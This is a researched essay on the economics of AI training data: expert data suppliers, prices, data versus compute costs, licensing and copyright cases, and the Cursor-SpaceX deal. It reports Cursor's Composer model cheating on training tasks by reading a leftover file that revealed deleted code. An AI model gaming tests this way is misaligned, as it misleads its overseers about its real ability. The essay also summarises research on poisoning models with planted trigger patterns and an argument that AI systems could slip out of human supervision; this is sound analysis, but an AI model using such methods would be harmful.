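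Two works from 2025 apply this reasoning to the whole economy. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. Governments funded by natural resources often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing people's work. Drago and Laine expect companies and states to lose their reason to invest in ordinary people once AI does the work. They think companies will first hire fewer junior staff, then replace more senior staff as AI improves, because a company that keeps workers who cost more than AI will lose to competitors that don't.

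*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people control institutions in two ways. They vote, strike and choose what to buy, and they also have influence because institutions can't function without them. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century. Even brutal governments have needed people to work and fight for them, which limited how badly those governments could treat everyone. Forethought's warning about coups rests on the same idea.

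Drago and Laine mostly fear that power will go to the people who own or control AI, while Kulveit and colleagues think it could also pass to AI systems themselves, as companies delegate decisions that are too fast and complex for anyone to supervise. In that case, even the owners of the chips might eventually lose control.

Voting is the most obvious reply to both. Retired people don't supply labour, but governments still pay their pensions, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that votes would become weaker too. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, and companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This is plausible, but it would take several steps after people lost their jobs, and voters could act at any of them while they still had power. For example, a government could tax AI companies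 or restrict automation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, about the pace of change. Scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI, but these may not go together, since mass unemployment could lead to unrest or new laws that slow AI development. Drago and Laine themselves list regulation, unions and sceptical managers as things that could slow the change, and they reject the idea that the outcome is inevitable. They also expect AI to be slower to learn work that is hard to judge objectively, which fits the problems with rubrics.

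In the Future of Life Institute interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discusses a further barrier, tacit knowledge, which people use at work but have never written down. For example, an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can explain why. She has bargaining power as long as only she has that knowledge. If she turns it into examples and grading criteria for a developer, she may be well paid, but the developer can keep using them after she leaves.

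The evidence from AI training supports only the first part of these arguments. Developers have replaced a large share of routine human judgements, and they now depend more on people who can set hard problems, write good reference answers and notice when a grader is wrong. Those specialists can charge a lot while their skills are scarce. But they are far fewer than the people affected by AI, and nothing obliges them to bargain for anyone else.

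## 2024 to 2026: the market for expert-made training data

Specialists who make training data usually work through a data supplier rather than directly for an AI developer. The supplier recruits them, checks their work and sells it to developers. The best known are three American companies: Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. The industry began with simple jobs such as marking stop signs in photographs, then moved on to the preference comparisons that RLHF needs. Mercor came later. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026), three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to recruit engineers for technology companies. They switched to training data because so many AI developers asked them for professionals who could produce it.

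### How a supplier makes a task

Developers wanted expert-made data because chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable at real work. Automatic grading had helped with programming but didn't work for financial analyses or advertisements, so developers paid professionals to write down what a good one looks like.

The finished product usually has a task, an environment in which the model attempts it, and a way to grade the result. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) ("AI data companies are fierce") gives the example of a boss who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting with somebody in Shanghai next week. The supplier builds a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system, and fills them with messages that reveal whom the boss is meeting and when. If the model sends an email, the mailbox has to change as a real one would. The supplier must also reset everything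 before the next attempt and keep the data from simultaneous attempts separate.

Some suppliers make these simulated offices more realistic by buying the internal records of failed companies. Humanlaya, a Chinese supplier, looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 people at their peak. Old emails show what employees did but rarely why, so the supplier still needs people who have done the job.

Those people also write much of the grading criteria. A program can confirm that the model sent an email, but the email may have gone to the wrong person or lacked its attachment, and someone has to judge whether the trip is well planned. Experts break this judgement down into a rubric, which has 40 or 50 criteria for some tasks and occasionally more than 100. One Mercor worker, whom 科技迷M calls Katya, wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and an exhaustive list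 of what made the answer ideal. Each task took her several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

Developers have become more careful buyers. They now train models with and without a batch of data to see whether it helps, and some have blacklisted suppliers of poor-quality data. Faulty tasks are common even in well-known collections. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and a check of 138 of its tasks found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

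### What the data costs

硅星人's industry sources describe prices far higher than those for image labels. The table compares these prices with workers' pay, as reported in Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) for China, and in *Feeding the machine* and TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* for the United States. Dollar figures for China are approximate.

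| Item | Price | Who pays whom |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a user's actions in an app | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) | A Chinese developer pays a supplier |
| Record of a complete work process | up to about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | A Chinese developer pays a supplier |
| A professional's worked example | 100 to 500 yuan ($15 to $75) | Alibaba's or ByteDance's platform pays the professional |
| An hour of work for Surge AI | about $30 | Surge AI pays the worker |
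| An hour of a sought-after specialist's time | up to $200 | Mercor pays the specialist |

The gap between the Chinese prices isn't all profit, because the items differ and a supplier also pays for software, reviewers and rejected work. Suppliers usually set a price by adding these costs to what an expert's time is worth. They can spread the costs over several customers if the contract lets them sell the same dataset more than once.

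A fairly small amount of data can noticeably improve a model. Mercor reported in September 2026 that its specialists had prepared 1,928 tasks to further train Qwen3.5, a large open-weight model. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. At $1,500 each, the training tasks would have cost about $2.9 million. However, Mercor was testing its own product, and the model still failed nearly three-quarters of the time.

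### Comparing spending on data and compute

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that data labelling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as the compute used to train that year's leading models. The data figure is the sum of the estimated revenues of the major suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The compute figure is the sum of the reported costs of the final training runs for models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

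Zhu and Kang also worked through two models whose developers had disclosed more detail. MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and SkyRL-SQL turns questions into database queries. They assumed that each training item would cost $100 if a person made it. The last row of the table shows the price per item at which data and compute would cost the same.

| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
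|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $500,000 | $360 |
| Training items | 140,000 | 600 |
| Data cost at $100 an item | $14 million | $60,000 |
| Data cost divided by compute cost | 28 | 167 |
| Break-even price per item | $3.57 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than compute even if their price were ten times too high, and the break-even prices support this. A hundred dollars is also reasonable for a task that takes a specialist two hours. But that is the price of recreating the data by hand, and neither developer necessarily paid close to that much. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on existing exam and competition questions. The compute figures are low because they cover only extra training for existing models, and $360 would not be enough to pretrain a useful language model.

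The 3.1 ratio has its own problems. It uses suppliers' revenue to stand for leading developers' spending, but suppliers have other customers, and developers also produce data themselves. The first error overstates developers' spending and the second understates it, so the net effect is hard to determine. The compute figure clearly understates what a developer needs, since it leaves out experiments, failed runs, data centres and the chips used to answer users. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they excluded infrastructure and earlier research. A developer can also reuse good tasks for its next model, but it has to pay for new computing each time.

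The estimate of growth is much less believable. It has data labelling costs rising 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, compared with 1.3-fold for compute, and attributes the rise largely to Mercor. But Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024 and Surge AI about $1.2 billion. If their combined revenue had grown 88-fold, it would have been only about $24 million in 2023. Mercor grew very fast, but Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts its annualised revenue at just $34.6 million at the end of 2024, too little to have had much effect on the total.

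More recent figures suggest that compute is the larger expense. Will Depue's *A Stargate for Data* put spending across all data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year in July 2026, excluding developers' own efforts. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, seven times as much. If a tenth of that went on final training runs, they would cost $5 billion, and OpenAI would have to buy more than 70% of what the suppliers sell to spend as much on data. Zhu and Kang may therefore have been right, in a narrow sense, that data was the larger expense, but a frontier developer still needs far more money for compute than for data.

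### Depue's case that data is becoming scarcer

Even a cheap input can limit progress, and Depue, who has worked at OpenAI, thinks data is becoming such an input. Developers got decades of internet writing that nobody had produced for them, but that was a one-time supply and they are using it up. Reinforcement learning let them use another free source, mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, but hard ones are running out too. Much of the remaining data was never on the web. It is in companies' private records, or known only to people who understand how a job is done in practice.

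Depue expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, which would require spending to almost double every year from its 2026 level. He thinks it would be worth the money because the last few gaps in a model's abilities matter most. A dataset that improves a model by one percentage point may be worth little at first, but a great deal if it takes the model from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it. Mercor estimates that leading developers have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, but it has a commercial interest in selling them more.

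He also argues that data will divide developers more than chips will, because everybody can buy the same chips, whereas exclusive data will make models increasingly different. He credits focused data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment that separates the effect of the data from that of the compute or the research teams. Those two companies also have far more chips than most developers, which weakens his case for treating compute as a commodity.

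One reader of Depue's essay also thought that companies with valuable records would refuse to sell them, and that developers should instead build models that learn on the job without sending data back to the developer. Another noted that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single shock, which suggests that today's models need so much data because of how they are designed. Depue had already argued in the essay that better learning methods are hard to predict, and that no method can learn from information nobody has recorded. The second point is true of a company's unwritten procedures, but a model that could learn them by watching a few employees would need far fewer paid examples.

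The way suppliers sell data is another problem for his argument. They design some datasets for one developer and promise not to sell them to anyone else, but they offer others to several buyers. Data that a competitor can also buy may improve both companies' models without giving either an advantage.

### Customers who can leave

AI developers can switch data suppliers quickly, as Scale AI learned in 2025. Meta bought about half of the company for roughly $14 billion that June. Google, Scale AI's largest customer, then planned to leave, according to Reuters reporting cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Rival developers worried about leaks of technical and strategic information, since a supplier's orders show what a developer wants its next model to be good at. Google DeepMind is now among Mercor's main customers.

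Meta's purchase of one of the largest suppliers was close to a real version of the withdrawal test. The supplier became unacceptable to Meta's rivals, and they moved their business to competing suppliers that could recruit similar people. Palazzolo notes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that even in ordinary times, data companies are important but not absolutely crucial, and their customers sometimes cut spending. Developers would have a much harder time if all the suppliers withdrew together, but the suppliers compete fiercely and have no obvious reason to do so.

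The supplier Mercor has grown quickly while still depending on a few buyers. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products rely on. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its gross revenue to its contractors, or roughly $410 million for those six months, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a summary of The Information's reporting.

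Exclusive data gives its owner an advantage only while it stays secret. In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor through its software supply chain and stole four terabytes of data, according to 硅星人. Meta stopped working with Mercor and had not resumed by July. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* warned that the theft could weaken the American lead in specialised data.

Losing Meta as a customer hardly slowed Mercor's growth. Its annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June, about twice its level at the start of the year. Industry-wide demand was strong enough for Mercor to manage without one large customer, and Meta could also manage without Mercor. Simultaneous cuts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would hurt Mercor more.

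In November 2026 Mercor announced $750 million in funding at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier. Part of the money went to employees who sold shares (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Mercor wants to use some of the rest to rely less on AI developers. It plans to help ordinary companies test and train models for their own work, often starting from an open-weight model, and expects AI developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If that happens, Mercor will be better able to refuse a developer's terms, and it will have given many more companies some ability to shape models, though not to build frontier ones.

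### Suppliers for Chinese developers

Chinese developers already buy American expertise. Two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard from executives at Tencent and ByteDance that the six largest Chinese developers spend an estimated $500 million a year with American data suppliers. That would be about 7% of Depue's total. EconoTimes reports that a ChinaTalk investigation linked nine suppliers to work for Chinese developers. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

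Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and to seek business from Chinese model developers, Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor for selling to China. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company had Chinese clients but said they accounted for less than 1% of revenue. Foody rejected accusations that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

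According to *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants data suppliers that hope to win US government contracts to stop working for Chinese developers. That could persuade suppliers that want government work. However, a ban on such work would be harder to enforce than a restriction on chips, because a supplier can send a dataset over the internet and a specialist can take the same knowledge to another company.

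Chinese developers are also getting their own suppliers. In September 2026 UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba and Tencent among the possible investors. It has published 3,213 cases based on the judgement of medical, financial and legal experts, with about 22 grading criteria for each. Copula Lab, whose founders came from MiniMax, is developing long financial tasks in Chinese. According to 硅星人's estimate, the Chinese market is six months to a year behind the American one.

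It is unclear how much Chinese developers would lose if the Americans withdrew. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge AI played a major part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. But 硅星人 reports that Moonshot rarely buys data from outside, while DeepSeek employs staff to buy it. China's National Data Administration also called in June 2026 for industry experts to take a larger part in producing training data. An American withdrawal would therefore probably delay some Chinese projects and then give UniPat and its competitors more customers.

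### What the workers gained and lost

Some professionals earn good money from this work, and some enjoy it. Katya had lost her career in content marketing to AI, and an invitation to train a model to do that work upset her. But she found the project interesting and the pay very good, and felt she had a real job again. Two days after she began, while she was saving for a deposit on a flat, the project stopped without warning, and a manager later announced that it was over. When Mercor next offered her a job, on a Sunday evening, she had 45 minutes before the introductory call, and she worked until she had to sleep.

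Mercor requires monitoring software on its workers' computers. Most of the workers 科技迷M describes used false names because they feared retaliation. Managers told Katya only that she was working for "the client", and it is hard for workers to bargain with a company when they don't know which company it is or how much it needs them.

The surplus of experts also weakens contractors' bargaining power. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but only about 30,000 work through it in a given week. That is more than 160 registered experts for each one working. Many of them couldn't do a particular job, and a specialist in a rare branch of medicine can still ask for a high price, but someone with ordinary writing skills can't. If 30,000 people shared the contractors' two-thirds of revenue in the first half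 of 2026, they averaged about $520 a week each, which is useful as a second income but too little to replace a professional salary.

Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Since payments to contractors are its main direct cost, experts would then receive at most 44% of what customers pay, compared with about two-thirds now. The margin could rise because Mercor sells more software, without any cut in experts' pay. Either way, investors are betting that most of the growth will go to the company.

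Workers usually give up the rights to what they make. Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers and architects once for each worked example, which can take hours to produce, and keep broad commercial rights that let them sell it or train on it for years. The knowledge most valuable to a developer is what an employer won't share. TechCrunch reports that Mercor recruits former employees who can describe how an industry works from the inside, and once looked for a start-up's technology chief who could give it access to a large working codebase. Like Drago's experienced nurse, these people lose their bargaining power once they hand over what they know.

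Organising has been difficult. Workers are suing Scale AI and Surge AI in California over unpaid wages and their classification as contractors instead of employees. WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors who rated Google's AI products, many of them employed through GlobalLogic, had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two of them complained to the National Labor Relations Board of unfair dismissal. The same month, according to Business Insider, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 of the people who trained its chatbot Grok, roughly a third of that team. xAI said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Specialists benefited to some extent from generalists' job losses, which makes it harder for the two groups to act together.

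### What the text would have cost

Even badly paid data workers earn something, unlike most people whose writing was used in pretraining. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes that a worker types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a 70,000-word novel takes 1.6 days of continuous typing and costs $150.

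A modern dataset of ten trillion tokens contains about 7.5 trillion words. Typing them would take 4.2 billion hours and cost $16 billion, more than twice what all the data suppliers now receive in a year. For most of the 64 models, Kandpal and Raffel estimate that the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. For GPT-4 it would cost about 300 times as much. They deliberately assume a low wage and typing speed. By their method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition.

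This is an estimate of what the work might deserve rather than what writers could obtain, since developers already have their text. Kandpal and Raffel also value every word equally, although a developer would discard many web pages rather than pay even a fraction of a cent per word for them.

A law requiring developers to pay people for training text could leave even fewer companies able to build frontier models, rather than spreading control over AI as some hope. One analysis of ten organisations found that eight would have owed more than 10% of a year's revenue for their training text, and three would have owed more than a full year's revenue. Only the wealthiest companies could afford that.

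## 2023 to 2026: owners of text, code and usage records bargain with AI developers

Publishers, authors and software companies have tried to get more for their data than individual writers can. Some have negotiated licences, others have sued, and one company with valuable records sold itself to a company with far more chips. How much each can demand depends on how much worse a model would be without its data. Researchers were already studying that question before ChatGPT existed.

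### Why small data strikes fail

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways people can pressure a technology company that relies on their data. In a data strike, people withhold or delete data. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data, for example by playing music they dislike to confuse a recommendation system. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor.

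A small strike barely hurts a large company, because each additional piece of data improves a model less than the one before. Under DeepMind's formula for language models, with the corrected constants, losing a random tenth of Chinchilla's training text would have raised its predicted loss from 1.974 to 1.977. Losing half the text, as in a strike by half the world's writers, would have raised it to 1.996, cancelling most of Chinchilla's improvement over DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, at 2.000.

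The formula treats all text alike, so it understates how much a strike could hurt a model's performance on a single subject. Vincent and colleagues expect targeted strikes to do disproportionate damage, for instance if fans of one film genre all delete their ratings. But service usually worsens most for the strikers themselves, because the system has less data about them.

Old data is a harder problem because a right to have it deleted achieves little if the company can keep a model that has already learned from it. There is a precedent for a stronger remedy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Contributors to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, could not even make deletions last. When the site announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024,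 some of them removed or defaced their own answers in protest, but the site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts.

Helping a competitor looks more promising, because a company with little data gains a lot from the first batch. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best possible performance. The competitor still needs money and customers, and it needs chips if it is building a large language model. Vincent and colleagues noted that GPT-3 took so much computing power that people who improve Wikipedia may mostly be helping the richest companies.

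### How few people can steer a model

A group that can't damage a model may still be able to change it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied people who alter their own data in a coordinated way. Suppose a freelancing website trains a model to label résumés with skills. Some freelancers add the same rare symbol to their résumés and give them all the same label, so that the model learns to connect the two. If the company's model fits its data perfectly, the share of people who have to take part is at most:

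α = Δξ / (1 − S + Δξ)

S is the success rate the group wants, the share of résumés with the symbol to which the model gives the chosen label. ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the symbol. Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly that ordinary data points to some other label.

A small group can succeed if it picks a pattern that hardly anyone else uses. Suppose Δ is 1, the worst case, and the target is 90%. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 already has the symbol, the group needs 0.0001 / 0.1001, or about 0.1% of people, which is 30 résumés in a collection of 30,000. If one in 100 has it, the group needs about 9%, or 2,700 résumés.

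Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 real résumés in more than 2,000 training runs. Altering fewer than 100 résumés was enough for nearly perfect success when participants could change both the text and the label, and altering a few hundred was enough when they could change only the text.

This influence helps freelancers who want a website to notice them, but it makes a poor threat. The model works as before on every résumé without the symbol, so the company loses almost nothing. If the company discovers the symbol, it can delete the résumés that contain it, which, as Vincent and colleagues point out, turns the poisoning into an ordinary data strike. Coordination is also difficult. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that inconsistent participation weakens a group, so organisers may do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit more people. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025)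 cites earlier findings on free-riding, where people leave the effort to others and hope to share the benefit.

The experiment used a small model that sorts résumés into ten categories. A frontier developer has more chances to remove or override a planted pattern, because it filters trillions of tokens from many sources and then trains its model further on data it has chosen.

### A single seller for the web

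If individuals can't bargain, a public body could do it for them. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a national data trust that would collect the web's text and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. It would also control access to the preference data that paid annotators produce. The money could go to artists, to websites that developers rely on, and to people who lose their jobs to AI. The trust could also demand audits of the models, which would give the public some influence over how they behave.

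The trust would need a way to check that developers weren't also using other data. Chan and colleagues suggest technical verification, regulation and rewards for developers who comply. They acknowledge that this would take a lot of political will, and that model-generated data could weaken the trust's position.

Developers already have copies of the web and can generate much more of their own training text than they could in 2023. A trust would therefore get most of its power from the law that created it, because a government that can forbid training on other data can make developers pay even for text they could easily replace. A national trust would not have this power over developers abroad.

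### What publishers and authors obtained

Without a trust, owners have made their own deals. Before its 2024 stock market listing, Reddit told investors that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to license articles from News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, for a reported $250 million or more over five years. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, then licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year.

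These sums matter to a publisher but are small for a frontier developer. News Corp's deal averages about $50 million a year, a thousandth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Reddit receives the payments for its data, though its users wrote the posts and cast the votes that make the data useful.

Book authors obtained the largest sum. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception to US copyright. He also allowed the company to buy and scan printed books, but not to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each.

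That is 20 times what Kandpal and Raffel estimated it would cost to have someone type a novel, but the price reflects the piracy more than the value of the text. Anthropic could have bought a copy of each book for less than $10 million in total, at $20 a copy, and scanned them legally under Alsup's ruling. The settlement required the company to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models. Anthropic had raised $13 billion that month, almost nine times the cost of the settlement.

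Other courts have disagreed about training. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors because they had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought authors in other cases could often win by showing that AI-generated books would flood the market for theirs. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, a start-up that copied Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal cases to build a competing search tool.

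Programmers have had less success. A group sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code, and by mid-2024 a judge had dismissed most of its claims.

European courts also considered whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025 a London court decided that Stability AI's image model did not, and a week later a Munich court decided that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised. If higher courts adopt the Munich view, a copyright owner might be able to stop a company from offering a model, which would give the owner far more control than refusing to supply new text.

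So far, none of these licences, settlements or rulings has forced out a frontier developer or created one. The clearest case of a data owner stopping an AI developer is that of Ross, a start-up that closed in early 2021, four years before it lost in court, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. Copyright claims can therefore defeat a start-up more easily than a company that can pay $1.5 billion.

### Cursor exchanges its independence for chips

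Private usage records should give their owner more power than published text, because nobody else can scrape them. The company behind Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI models, had a very large collection of these records. More than half of Fortune 500 companies used Cursor, according to Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026). The company could learn from what developers asked for and how AI agents carried it out in real projects.

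Cursor's own coding models, called Composer, had improved noticeably with each increase in compute. But in April 2026 Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would train future models on SpaceX's Colossus machines.

Cursor built its next model, Composer 2.5, on another company's pretraining, and it came third on an independent index of coding agents, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Handyai's *Model Drop* reports that Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the compute budget.

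Many of the training tasks for Cursor's Composer model were generated automatically from real software. An AI agent deleted one feature from a working program and left the rest running. Composer then had to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests checked the result. The model sometimes cheated, once by finding a leftover file that revealed part of the deleted code. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version, so even a company with plenty of human records relied heavily on automatic grading.

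Under the April agreement, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work. Cursor had reportedly been hours away from raising $2 billion from investors. That would have been enough to rent about 114,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for R1. Colossus had the equivalent of a million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years earlier. Cursor could therefore have stayed independent and rented a lot of compute, though far less than SpaceX offered.

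SpaceX chose to buy Cursor in June, two trading days after its stock market debut, and paid entirely in shares. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts Cursor's annualised revenue at nearly $2.6 billion, so SpaceX paid about 23 times that. The purchase closed on 14 August. Cursor (2026) told customers that it would now have "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" and could offer better models more cheaply.

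SpaceX's $60 billion also bought engineers, customers and a fast-growing business, not just the records. According to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) ("Cursor is renamed Grok Build"), Cursor brought in $608 million between the closing date and the end of September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year.

### How good the Grok models were

The two companies released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, on 8 July 2026, before the purchase closed. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data. That is more than the 1.4 trillion tokens in Chinchilla's training set. Only part of the Cursor data is human feedback data, because it contains existing software and the work of AI agents as well as people's requests and corrections.

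Elon Musk called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class", after Anthropic's family of large models, and a company chart showed it beating Opus 4.8 on several tests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it behind Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. But Grok 4.5 scored 16 points more than Grok 4.3 and beat all of Google's models. On coding, it matched GPT-5.5 at a much lower cost.

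The gain in rank didn't last. By 17 July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 59 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Eight days after Grok 4.5 came out, Moonshot, which had made the model Composer 2.5 was built on, was ahead of Cursor's new partner.

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it just behind two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62. Musk then predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" (Axios, *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). The table gives some of the company's own results from Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. Higher scores are better on every test.

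| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0: software engineering | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE: software engineering | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: long tasks on a command line | 20.3% | 37.6% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AA Briefcase: long office tasks | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| EEBench: electrical engineering | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
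| Harvey: legal work | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional: clinical reasoning | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Musk's prediction was too optimistic, because Grok 4.7 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the seven tests, and Sol was already available when he made the prediction. Grok 4.7 also trailed Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 on four. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* page gives Grok 4.7 a score of 35, but apparently on a harder version of the index, so the score isn't comparable with Grok 4.6's 61.

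### Separating the records from the chips

SpaceX went from well behind the leaders to close behind them in a few months, and Cursor's records may have been a large part of the reason. But the companies changed several things at once. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor said it was also working with SpaceX on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total compute. Cursor didn't name that model, but it was presumably Grok 4.5. Developing Grok 4.5 also involved new scientific and office tasks, Cursor's engineers, and practice environments built by large groups of AI agents. The companies haven't published results for the same model trained with the same compute but without the records, which would settle the question.

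Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, can't settle the question either. Cursor had accidentally trained Grok 4.5 on an old copy of its codebase, which gave the model an unfair advantage on the benchmark, so the company left the model's CursorBench result out of its announcement.

The Grok 4.7 results suggest that the usage records were not decisive on their own. Grok's clearest leads are in law and electrical engineering, although decisive records should have made it strongest at programming. Fable 5.1 beats it by 5.5 points on Cursor's test of software engineering. Cursor attributes the improvement over Grok 4.6 to a larger model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, both of which take more compute. Some of the gain may also come from longer reasoning, since most of Grok 4.7's scores are at a higher effort setting than Grok 4.6's.

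Cursor's records gave its owners something to sell, but the programmers whose work Cursor had recorded took no part in the negotiations and had no say over which developer would train on that work. Large business customers were in a somewhat better position because they had agreements about where data goes, which Futurum Group expected the deal to reopen. A single programmer could switch to another coding tool, but switching would not remove the records already collected.

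Other AI developers had more leverage, because Cursor's customers also used their models. If customers left after losing their favourite models, the supply of new usage records would shrink. In August OpenAI said it would cut off Cursor's access on 12 November. It later extended the deadline without giving a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). According to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November and has continued to support models from Anthropic and Google in it.

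### Leading without the most data

Anthropic's success is the main argument against treating private data as decisive. In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five companies on several possible sources of advantage.

| Company | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Automation of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
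| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

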